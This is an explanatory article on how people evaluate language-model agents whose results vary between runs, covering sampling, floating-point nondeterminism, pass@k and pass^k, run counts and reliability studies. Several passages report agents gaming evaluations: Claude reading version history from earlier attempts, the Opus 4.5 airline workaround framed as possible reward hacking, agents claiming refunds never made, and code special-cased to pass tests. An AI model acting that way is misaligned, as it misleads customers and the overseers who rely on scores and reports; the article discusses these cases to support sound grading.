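# Human Evaluation of Language-Model Agents Whose Results Vary Between Runs

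## What does it mean for an agent's results to vary, and where do people come in?

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so that it acts, sees the result and acts again until it stops. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, prepare insurance paperwork and trace faults in computer systems. An agent given the same task twice may take different steps and finish with different results. One good result is therefore weak evidence that the next will be good, and somebody has to decide which results are good enough. Human evaluation is the part of this work that people do. They read what an agent did, judge what it produced, and accept or reject it.

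Lassiter and Bent (2026) note in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word "agent" in conflicting ways since the 1970s and that leading AI companies still define it differently. OpenAI emphasizes independence in carrying out a user's tasks, while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and tool use. However, the agents both companies sell share a mechanism, which is easier to describe than the word is to define.

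### From language model to agent

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where the next word is "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" will appear about a third of the time (0.44 × 0.77 ≈ 0.34). A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these draws, and each one affects the probabilities for later tokens.

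On its own, the model only produces text. The harness is the software around it that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to, for example, run a command or search a database. The harness carries out each tool call, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model, until the model replies with a final message. A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and a small difference near the start can change every step after it.

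Neither the model nor the harness does the task alone, so a test of an agent tests both together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. For testing purposes, the same model in a different harness is a different agent.

### One refund, start to finish

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to return a water bottle that cost $54.04. This example simplifies a task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tests in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent can talk to the customer, read the shop's policy, look up orders and record a return in the shop's database.

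A run is one attempt at this task from a clean start, with the database reset and nothing left over from earlier attempts. The clean start matters because an agent can use leftover material to do better than it otherwise would. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts.

The transcript is the full record of the run: the agent's messages to the customer, each tool call, and what the tools returned. The outcome is the state of the world when the run ends, which here means whether the database holds a return for the right item and amount, to the right card. The transcript may not match the outcome, because an agent may end by telling the customer that the money is on its way when the database shows no refund. In software work, too, the main product is usually the changed code on the user's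 machine, and Bolin treats the closing message mainly as the signal that the loop has ended.

A grader is whatever scores a run. A program can compare the database after the run with the expected entry. A model judge, which is a language model acting as a grader, can assess the transcript against written criteria. A reviewer, who is a person acting as a grader, can examine the transcript, the outcome or both and give a verdict. Many teams combine these graders because each has its own strengths and drawbacks. In Anthropic's example of an agent handling a refund for a frustrated customer, programs check that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100 and closed the ticket, while a model judge assesses whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly.

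### Three kinds of variation

Several runs of the water-bottle task may differ only in their route. The agent may read the policy before or after finding the order, and it may ask the customer one question or three, but every run ends with the same $54.04 going back to the same card. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates two layers within a route, the sequence of tools that the agent calls and the arguments it passes to them, such as an order number. The distinction is useful because the agent can call the same tools in the same order in two runs and still pay out different sums.

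Anthropic advises teams to grade what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee. This is a sensible default, but the path sometimes matters. If an agent pays the refund before it confirms that the bottle has arrived, and a fault then stops the run, the shop has paid for goods that it may never receive. Yao and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their scoring program, which would pass a run in which the agent recorded the return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's policy requires.

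A difference in outcome can look like a difference in route when the grader checks too little. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for testing agents' behaviour directly, imagines two coding agents that both pass every test. One has written special cases for the inputs that were failing, and the other has repaired the underlying fault. Their scores match, but their code differs, so the outcomes differ too. The refund agent that Lassiter and Bent describe sometimes confirms receipt, restocks the item and refunds the customer, and sometimes only refunds the customer. The customer sees no difference, but the shop's stock records are wrong when the agent skips the restocking.

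Runs can also end in different outcomes that are equally acceptable. Suppose the shop will refund either a credit card or a gift card, and the customer has no preference. One run may refund the credit card and another the gift card, so the database entries differ even though both are correct. Yao and colleagues faced this problem when they built their tests. If an instruction left out the preferred payment method, the simulated customer might answer differently each time, and the final database would change. They wanted a program to do the grading, so they removed the ambiguity. They wrote an instruction, ran an agent on it, read the transcript and revised the wording, repeating this until they were certain that only one outcome was possible. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked every task on which the agent rarely or never succeeded. Grading is therefore fast and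 objective, but the tests contain no task with two right answers, even though real customers often leave such details out.

Variation does damage when only some of the outcomes are acceptable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of an airline's agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice. Either the approvals or the denials are errors, depending on the refund policy. They add that treating customers in the same circumstances unequally can itself harm the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Two answers might therefore each be defensible alone but unacceptable together. In their tests of 15 models, incorrect charges and refunds were the most frequent rule violation on the *τ-bench* tasks, although they relied on a model judge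 to find the violations.

### Why the intent matters

When two runs leave different database entries, a grader can see that they differ without knowing what anybody wanted, but can't tell from the entries alone whether the difference is harmless. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), for instance, a model judge reads two transcripts and decides whether they reach the same outcome in the respects that matter to the task, without access to the hidden task instructions or the score. This measures consistency, or how alike repeated runs are, and an agent that wrongly refused every refund would do very well on it. To decide whether a difference is acceptable, a grader needs to know the intent, which is what the person who set the task wanted, including whatever the written request left out, and the context in which the result will have its effect.

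The successor to *τ-bench* includes an airline whose policy forbids changes to basic economy bookings, and an agent passes by refusing them. In late 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 made such a change by combining two other parts of the policy. Any passenger could change cabin, and passengers in higher cabins could change flights, so the agent upgraded the customer first and then moved the flights. The benchmark counted this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", but granted that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as reward hacking, or satisfying a rule or a score in a way that defeats its purpose. Anthropic was more guarded in the system card, the technical report released with the model, where it described the same solution as a route to an outcome that the policy existed to prevent.

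The announcement and the system card report the same facts about the behaviour, but the announcement favours the stranded customer, while the system card gives more weight to the airline that wrote the policy. The written policy could not settle the matter because it listed forbidden methods without giving the reason for forbidding them. When the testers added that the policy was meant to prevent any path to a modification, the behaviour disappeared. Anthropic also advised against using this part of the benchmark to compare models.

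The same difficulty arises with the water bottle if the customer writes two days after the return period ends. In one run the agent refuses, and in another it offers store credit. A reviewer who knows that the manager allows small gestures of goodwill will pass both, but one who has only the written policy will probably fail the offer of credit.

### Three jobs for human evaluation

People judge agents' work at different times and for different purposes. Before release, they measure the agent. They write tasks, decide what counts as success, have the agent attempt the tasks repeatedly, and score the runs or check the scores that programs and model judges give. The result is a statement about the agent, for example that it handles nine in ten return requests correctly. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners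 between April and November 2025. They found developers working with experts in the relevant field to build test sets and validate responses.

Once the agent is at work, a person may have to approve a result or action before it takes effect. For example, the agent prepares a refund, and a member of staff checks it before any money moves. In one company that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent recommends how to respond to a fault in the company's systems, and engineers carry out the recommendation. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this arrangement changes how much reliability an agent needs. An erratic suggestion that would only annoy a reviewer becomes a failure when nobody has to approve it. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. This assumes that the person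 approving the work notices the errors.

The remaining job is to sample finished work. For example, someone reads a selection of last week's refunds to look for recurring faults, though it is too late to stop those refunds. Anthropic recommends reading a sample of transcripts every week. Two of the teams in the study by Pan and colleagues combine sampling with case-by-case review. A model judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence cases. People also review a random share of the high-confidence cases as a continuing check.

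Survey figures tend to merge these jobs. Pan and colleagues report that 74% of respondents with deployed agents rely on human checking, based on 31 answers to that question. This category includes experts, operators and end users who validate outputs, so the figure can't separate teams that measure their agents from those that only approve results one at a time.

An approval covers one run, while a measurement is meant to describe the agent. Suppose the refund is due in the airline example. A supervisor who sees a single run has a 60% chance of seeing a correct one. If it is correct, the supervisor will rightly approve it but learn very little about what the next customer can expect. A manager who deploys an agent after one good trial is mistaking a single result for a measurement of the agent, and that mistake can affect many later runs. A supervisor also cannot tell from a 90% success rate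 whether the refund now on the screen is among the 10% that are wrong.

Reviewers can measure an agent's performance from its finished work if they choose the work at random. Complaints are a poor substitute because, as Anthropic observes, user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. Any measurement applies only to the combination of model and harness that produced the runs. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep using older models alongside newer ones, because a newer model can break a workflow built and tested around the older one.

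## Why does the same agent give different results on the same task?

Two runs can differ even when the model, the harness and the task stay the same. The model may choose a different token at some step, or the tools, web pages and people the agent interacts with may behave differently.

### Sampling and temperature

The model computes a score for every token that might come next, and the software converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

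pᵢ = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability, and the sum runs over every token in the model's vocabulary. The temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the most likely token gets nearly all the probability. Raising the temperature narrows the gaps and makes unlikely tokens more probable.

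Suppose the refund agent has just read the customer's message, and only three tokens can come next: "check", "ask" and "refund", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "check" is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. Other temperatures give other probabilities for the same scores:

| Temperature | "check" | "ask" | "refund" |
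|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 56.3% | 28.9% | 14.8% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula is undefined at a temperature of 0 because it would divide by zero, so at this setting software picks the highest-scoring token every time. With no random choice involved, the same prompt should always produce the same text.

At a temperature of 1, two runs would pick the same one of these three tokens only about half the time (0.665² + 0.245² + 0.090² ≈ 0.51). Most choices in real text are more predictable than this one, but a transcript contains many of them. If two runs had a 99.9% chance of picking the same token at each step, they would have only a 37% chance of matching over 1,000 tokens.

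A model that always picks the most likely token tends to write bland text and can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next one more probable, as ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* explains. Developers accept randomness to avoid these problems. Users may have no control over it. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let them set the temperature. Scores can stay similar even when the text varies, however. In that study, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times, and its success rate stayed close to 96%.

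Sampling is also the easiest cause to remove, in principle. The "random" draws come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence of draws. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a tester who fixes the seed, the model, the prompt and the settings can reproduce a sampled text exactly if the computer also calculates exactly the same probabilities. Ensuring that the probabilities are identical is harder than it sounds.

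### Why temperature 0 still varies

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee that a model will produce identical text each time. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, first posted in August 2024, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times each, with the temperature at 0 and the seed fixed. Accuracy on the same questions differed by up to 15 percentage points between repetitions. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered 100 college mathematics questions and did not produce the same text all ten times for any of them. It answered 44 questions correctly every time, 44 only some of the time, and 12 never.

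Outside companies hosted all five models, so Atil and colleagues could only guess why the results varied. But when they ran the smallest model on their own machines, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, the variation disappeared. This suggested that the variation came from how companies serve models to many users at once, and later work has confirmed it.

The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, it gets 100.4, rounds this to 100, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

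A three-digit limit is realistic, since models commonly run in a 16-bit number format called BF16, which keeps the equivalent of between two and three decimal digits. Keeping more digits makes the errors smaller but does not remove them. The programming language Python normally keeps about 16 digits, but it still computes (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 and 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A token's score is the result of a very large number of such additions. If their order changes, the score shifts slightly. This usually makes no difference because the leading token is well ahead, but it can change which token leads when two are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which the same model was run on the same question with different hardware settings. In one configuration, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. In another, "have" led "know" by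 46.65% to 46.64%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the leading token, however small the lead, so the two answers continued with different words.

Yuan and colleagues repeated their tests in 12 configurations, combining two types of chip, two numbers of chips and three batch sizes. One small reasoning model's output differed between configurations on more than 90% of the problems in a mathematics test. When they switched to a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, the share fell to 2.2%. Since the model and the questions had not changed, that drop is strong evidence that rounding caused the differences.

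On a hosted service, the order of the additions changes with the number of users. The server processes waiting requests together in a batch, which makes better use of the chips. When the batch is large, each core (one of the many calculating units on a chip) can work out a whole sum by itself. When the batch is small, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and add their partial results. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding. The text that one customer receives can therefore depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same moment, even though the content of those requests isn't used to produce it.

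This account comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. He showed that a chip can repeat the same large calculation 1,000 times and return exactly the same result each time, and pointed out that the operations a model needs to generate text do not normally depend on which of the chip's cores finishes first. Many engineers, as well as Yuan and colleagues, had attributed the variation to parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order and their results being added up as they arrive. A server that received exactly the same batch again would return exactly the same answers, but users don't control the batch, so the answers look random to them.

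To test the explanation, Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model returned 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. At the next token, where the texts gave his birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The researchers then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical.

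The experiment used one prompt and one model, so the figure of 80 is little evidence of how often other prompts would vary. But the fix changed only the arithmetic and removed all the variation, which is convincing evidence for the proposed cause. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a smaller demonstration in which changing the batch did not always change the output. A single prompt at temperature 0 gave the same text alone, in batches of 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. The text differed only in a batch of eight, starting at token 58.

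Teams that run their own models can now avoid the problem. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang both have deterministic modes, though these are slower. Customers of commercial services depend on the provider, and *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reports that these services do not guarantee identical outputs even at temperature 0.

### How agents amplify small differences

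Queens is part of New York City, so a reader of those 1,000 biographies would hardly notice the split. But an agent acts on what the model writes, and the result of each action affects the probability of every later token. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a customer-support agent may respond to the same message by asking a clarifying question in one run, checking the account in another, and recommending that a person take over the case in a third. Each choice brings back different information, so the runs grow less alike as they continue.

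In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents' results vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark has 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project, and automated tests check the result. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses. Each combination attempted every task ten times at the temperature recommended by the model's developer and ten times at temperature 0, which produced 60,000 transcripts across 12 setups.

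A published benchmark score usually comes from a single pass, in which the agent attempts each task once. Bjarnason and colleagues ran ten passes per setup and found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst pass. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 28.8% of the tasks in its worst pass and 32.4% in its best. A developer who compared those two scores might conclude that the agent had improved, although nothing about it had changed. Total scores also hide some of the variation, because a newly solved task can cancel out a newly failed one.

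Temperature 0 did not make the scores steadier. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores scatter around their average, was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature in all six combinations of model and harness. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler harness, it was 0.7 percentage points at the recommended temperature and 1.2 at temperature 0. Ten passes give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these results are stronger evidence that temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation than that it increased it.

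Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs of the same task and found that the first differing token typically came within the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler harness, the median position of that token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0. The lower temperature delayed the split, but an agent's transcript is so long that almost all of the work still came afterward.

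One of their examples involves Django, a toolkit for building websites. Its Paginator component divides a long list into pages, and the task was to let programs loop over those pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted this twice at temperature 0 in the same harness. The reasoning in the two runs was identical for 93 tokens and differed from token 94, where one run continued with a plan to "search for the Paginator class" and the other with a plan to "check the Django source code".

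The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, but they led to different tool calls. In the first run, the agent assumed it knew which file held the component and searched only there. It had picked the right file, but it put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the syntax, and it failed the task. In the second run, the agent searched the whole surrounding directory, so it saw more of the code before it changed anything. It found the right place for the new code and passed.

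Bjarnason and colleagues trace the failure to the wording at token 94. The sequence of events fits that explanation, but a single pair of runs cannot establish how much the wording mattered. If the runs had swapped wording at that point, the first might still have put the code in the right place, and the second might still have made a mistake. A stronger test would restart the agent many times from each of the two phrases and compare the success rates. An early split also may not affect the result, since their measure counts any difference in wording, including a harmless one.

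Comparing agents' actions leaves out differences that are only in wording. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents 200 questions that each required facts from several documents. The agents' three tools let them search for a document, open it and submit an answer. Over ten runs of the same question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions, and Llama 3.1 70B followed 4.2. Llama's runs first diverged at the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. All the models ran at the same temperature, so some are evidently more likely than others to turn small differences into different actions.

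### Causes outside the model

The prompt can also change without the user's knowledge. Providers often insert the current date into the standing instructions that precede the user's request. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on questions whose answers do not depend on the date, changing only the date, day by day through 2024. A model's accuracy on its best and worst dates differed by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions, 7 on programming and 14 on mathematics. No date was consistently better than another.

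The gap between the best and worst days of a whole year exaggerates the variation a tester would normally see. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared causes of variation on one model, the date mattered only a little more than the batch size. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.78% of its average across dates and 0.61% across batch sizes. They also tested GPT-5.1, a hosted model, at temperature 0 over one week in December 2025. Its score on a set of difficult science questions moved by up to 4 points from day to day, but was identical every time they repeated a test on the same day. A team that runs the same test on Monday and Tuesday may therefore be using two different prompts, because the date in the prompt has changed.

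An agent's results can depend on the computer it works on. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes how Anthropic tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, changing only the limits on memory and processing power. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with each task's recommended allowance strictly enforced. This was partly because fewer runs crashed, but generous limits also made other approaches workable. On one statistics task, some models began by installing large data-analysis packages, and under a tight limit the machine ran out of memory during the installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it has not measured this effect.

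Results also vary because the agent's tools can return different information on each run. Hydari and Iqbal observe that a fixed seed does not stop a web page from changing or a database from timing out. The refund agent may look up the same order in two runs and find in the second that the parcel has since arrived. A tester can reset a test database before each run, but not the live web. The only way to keep web pages constant is to save copies and have the agent read those.

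Results also vary because the people an agent talks to vary, as do the models that simulate them in tests. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks from the *τ-bench* family. The agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on which model played the customer. The study ran each pairing only once per task, so ordinary variation between runs accounts for some of that difference, though probably not all 15 points. The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. This barely affected the score, but it saved the agent about one tool call on average in successful runs, making the work easier than the test's designers had intended. An ambiguous request can also change the agent's steps and the outcome, because the agent may interpret it differently each time.

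Over weeks or months, the model itself may change. Providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it or changing the name customers use to call it. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites an early case in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. Runs from before and after such an update come from different agents, so a team that pools them will mistake the change for random variation. Some providers let customers request a fixed version by name, which reduces this risk.

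Finally, scores can vary even when the agent's work is the same. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) examines a model judge that operates web pages built by coding models and rates them on a points scale. Claude Opus 4.7's rating had a standard deviation of 10.4 points when it built its pages afresh, and 8.5 points when the judge re-scored the same recorded sessions. For another model, repeated judging alone produced a standard deviation of 11.4 points. A team that sees two different scores from such a judge therefore cannot assume that the agent did anything different. To check, it can have the judge score one transcript several times before comparing scores from different runs.

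## How is the variation measured, and how many runs does it take?

The usual score for an agent is pass@1, the probability that a single run of a task succeeds, averaged over all the tasks in a test. For each task, a tester estimates this probability by dividing the number of successful runs, c, by the total number of runs, m. Testers usually run each task once, but running it several times also lets them estimate how often the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts and how often it succeeds in all k.

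### pass@k and pass^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. The standard way to estimate it comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's original Codex model. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k runs succeed, along with *τ-bench*. They wanted a measure for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. For one task with m runs and c successes, the estimates are:

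pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of m. The score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. When k is 1, both formulas reduce to c / m.

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in four out of five runs of the water-bottle task. Five runs contain ten different pairs. Both runs succeeded in six of them, so pass^2 is 60%. Only one run failed, so every pair contains at least one success, and pass@2 is 100%. Calculating these figures directly from the success rate makes pass^k too high and pass@k too low on average, because it allows the same run to be drawn more than once. In this example, squaring the 80% success rate gives 64% for pass^2, and subtracting the square of the 20% failure rate from 100% gives 96% for pass@2.

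Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, which is another reason to start each run clean. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes the cruder mistake of entering the number of test cases in the formula instead of the number of attempts. If a program has to pass ten test cases and passes only eight, it counts as one failed attempt, not eight successes in ten.

Any agent that succeeds occasionally will have a high pass@k if k is large enough. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, compares this to rolling a 20-sided die and hoping for one particular number. The chance is 5% per roll, but pass@100 is 99.4%. Brooker accepts the measure for simple tasks with a reliable grader and no person in the loop, where a program can try repeatedly and keep the attempt that worked, whereas an agent handling a customer's refund gets only one attempt.

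### Two agents with the same average

A steady agent that solves the same three quarters of the tasks on every run has a pass@1 of 75%, and so does an erratic agent that solves every task in three out of four runs.

| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Erratic agent | 75% | 98% | 42% |

The erratic agent's pass^3 is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, and its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

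Suppose the steady agent's failures all involve refunds to gift cards. The shop can send those requests to its staff and leave the others to the agent. The erratic agent fails just as often, but on a different quarter of the requests each time. No rule for sorting requests would catch its failures, so the staff would have to check every refund.

Even with the steady agent, this works only if the staff can recognize the difficult requests in advance. Repeated runs can show which tasks the agent always fails, but next week's customers will not repeat those tasks word for word, so somebody still has to work out what the tasks have in common.

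Real agents are a mixture of the two. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran the model DeepSWE-preview in the more elaborate of their two harnesses, pass@1 was 34.4%, pass@5 was 52.9% and pass^5 was 15.5%. In a typical set of five runs, the agent solved 15.5% of the tasks every time, failed 47.1% every time and had mixed results on the other 37.4%. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%, so the agent's results depended in large part on the task. A stronger model, Devstral-2, had a pass@1 of 63.5% in the simpler harness and mixed results on 27.1% of the tasks.

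### How many runs a comparison needs

A team that changes its agent usually wants to know whether the average score has gone up. How easily it can tell depends on how much the score varies by chance. Let s be the standard deviation of the score from one pass through the benchmark (one run of every task), d the smallest improvement the team wants to detect, and n the number of passes for each version of the agent.

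Averaging n passes reduces the standard deviation of the score from s to s / √n. The difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of s × √(2/n), because both averages contribute to it. Two equally good agents will rarely get the same average, so the team needs a threshold below which it ignores the difference. Setting the threshold at 1.96 (called z_a) standard deviations of the difference limits false alarms to 5%.

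If the improvement is real, the measured difference should usually exceed the threshold. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true difference d must be another 0.84 standard deviations above it. This number is called z_b. Therefore:

d = (z_a + z_b) × s × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 2 (z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

The median value of s in the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues was 1.5 percentage points. Detecting an improvement of 2 points therefore requires n = 2 × 2.8² × 1.5² / 2² = 8.8, or nine passes per agent. Detecting an improvement of 1 point requires n = 35.3, or 36 passes per agent. Both results match the table by Bjarnason and colleagues. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of passes needed. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, comparing two agents takes 9,000 runs for a 2-point difference and 36,000 for a 1-point difference.

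One pass per agent is far too few to detect differences this small. When s is 1.5 points, the scores of two identical agents will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time.

Large differences are much easier to detect. In the simpler harness, DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, and one pass at each setting would almost certainly have revealed the gap. The corresponding averages for Devstral-2 were 63.5% and 63.8%, a difference that would take about 330 passes at each setting to detect and would matter to few teams.

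The formula treats s as known, but a team that has made only two or three passes has a poor estimate of it. The formula also covers only the tasks in the benchmark. If the team wants to know how the agent will do on similar tasks outside it, the choice of tasks adds uncertainty that repeated runs can't remove. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends treating the tasks as a sample from a larger set and reporting the resulting standard error. It also warns against treating closely related questions, such as several about one passage of text, as independent. On some popular tests, correcting for this more than tripled the standard error.

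Anthropic also recommends comparing two models question by question, since both answer the same questions. Leading models tend to score poorly on the same questions, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between their scores. At a correlation of 0.5, subtracting the scores this way halves the variance of the difference without extra runs.

With a fixed budget, a team has to choose between more tasks and more runs of each task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that more tasks give a better estimate of the average. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs of the same task, 400 runs spread over 100 tasks give a standard error 68% lower than 400 runs spread over ten tasks. But running 400 tasks once each would not measure how consistent the agent is on the same task.

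### The intraclass correlation

Mustahsan and colleagues use a statistic from psychology and medicine, the intraclass correlation, to measure how far an agent's results depend on the task and how far on chance:

ICC = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

The variance between tasks measures how much the success rate differs from one task to another, and the variance within tasks measures how much the results differ between runs of the same task. The steady agent has an ICC of 1 because its results differ only between tasks, while the erratic agent has an ICC of 0 because its success rate is the same on every task.

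Mustahsan and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research, calculation or the use of tools. They ran each of the 165 questions in its validation set 64 times. They also tested eight setups on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark about combining facts from several documents. A model judge compared each answer with the correct one.

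On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 had a much higher ICC than GPT-4o, and Mustahsan and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 was more consistent as well as more capable. On FRAMES, GPT-5 was again more accurate but had a lower ICC, so they concluded that its answers there were less stable. However, the variances they report also give the probability that one of two runs of the same question is right and the other wrong, which is twice the variance within tasks.

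| Test and model | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, hardest level: GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA, hardest level: GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES: GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES: GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5's runs disagreed about twice as often as GPT-4o's, even though GPT-5's ICC was twice as high. GPT-4o failed nearly every question on nearly every run, so its success rate hardly differed between questions, and most of the variance came from its few successes. The ICC is useful for deciding whether one run per task is enough to tell which tasks are hard for an agent, but it is a poor guide to whether a customer who asks twice will get the same result. Mustahsan and colleagues note that a low ICC can mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks differ too little in difficulty.

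The ICC also takes many runs to estimate. The estimate settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier levels of GAIA, and after about 32 on the hardest. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it was 0.43 after two runs and 0.30 after 64.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured consistency across a wider range of models. Their February 2026 preprint covered 14 models. The version published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted the same 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*, five times each. The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever the provider allowed it and used one harness for each benchmark.

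They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its result. They calculated twelve measures of reliability. Four of these cover the consistency of the agent's outcome, route and resource use.

The outcome measure has changed since the preprint. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, the original formula was 1 − v / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded and v is their sample variance. When five runs give a mix of passes and fails, v always equals 1.25 × p(1 − p), so the formula gives 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0. If all five runs agreed, the score was 1. The average over all tasks was therefore the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

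The published scores confirm this. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for the 26 airline tasks gives an outcome consistency of 0.538, which is 14/26. Four readers noticed the problem, and the researchers replaced the formula with (2p − 1)², as they explain on their dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The new version gives partial credit when most of the runs agree:

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
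|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

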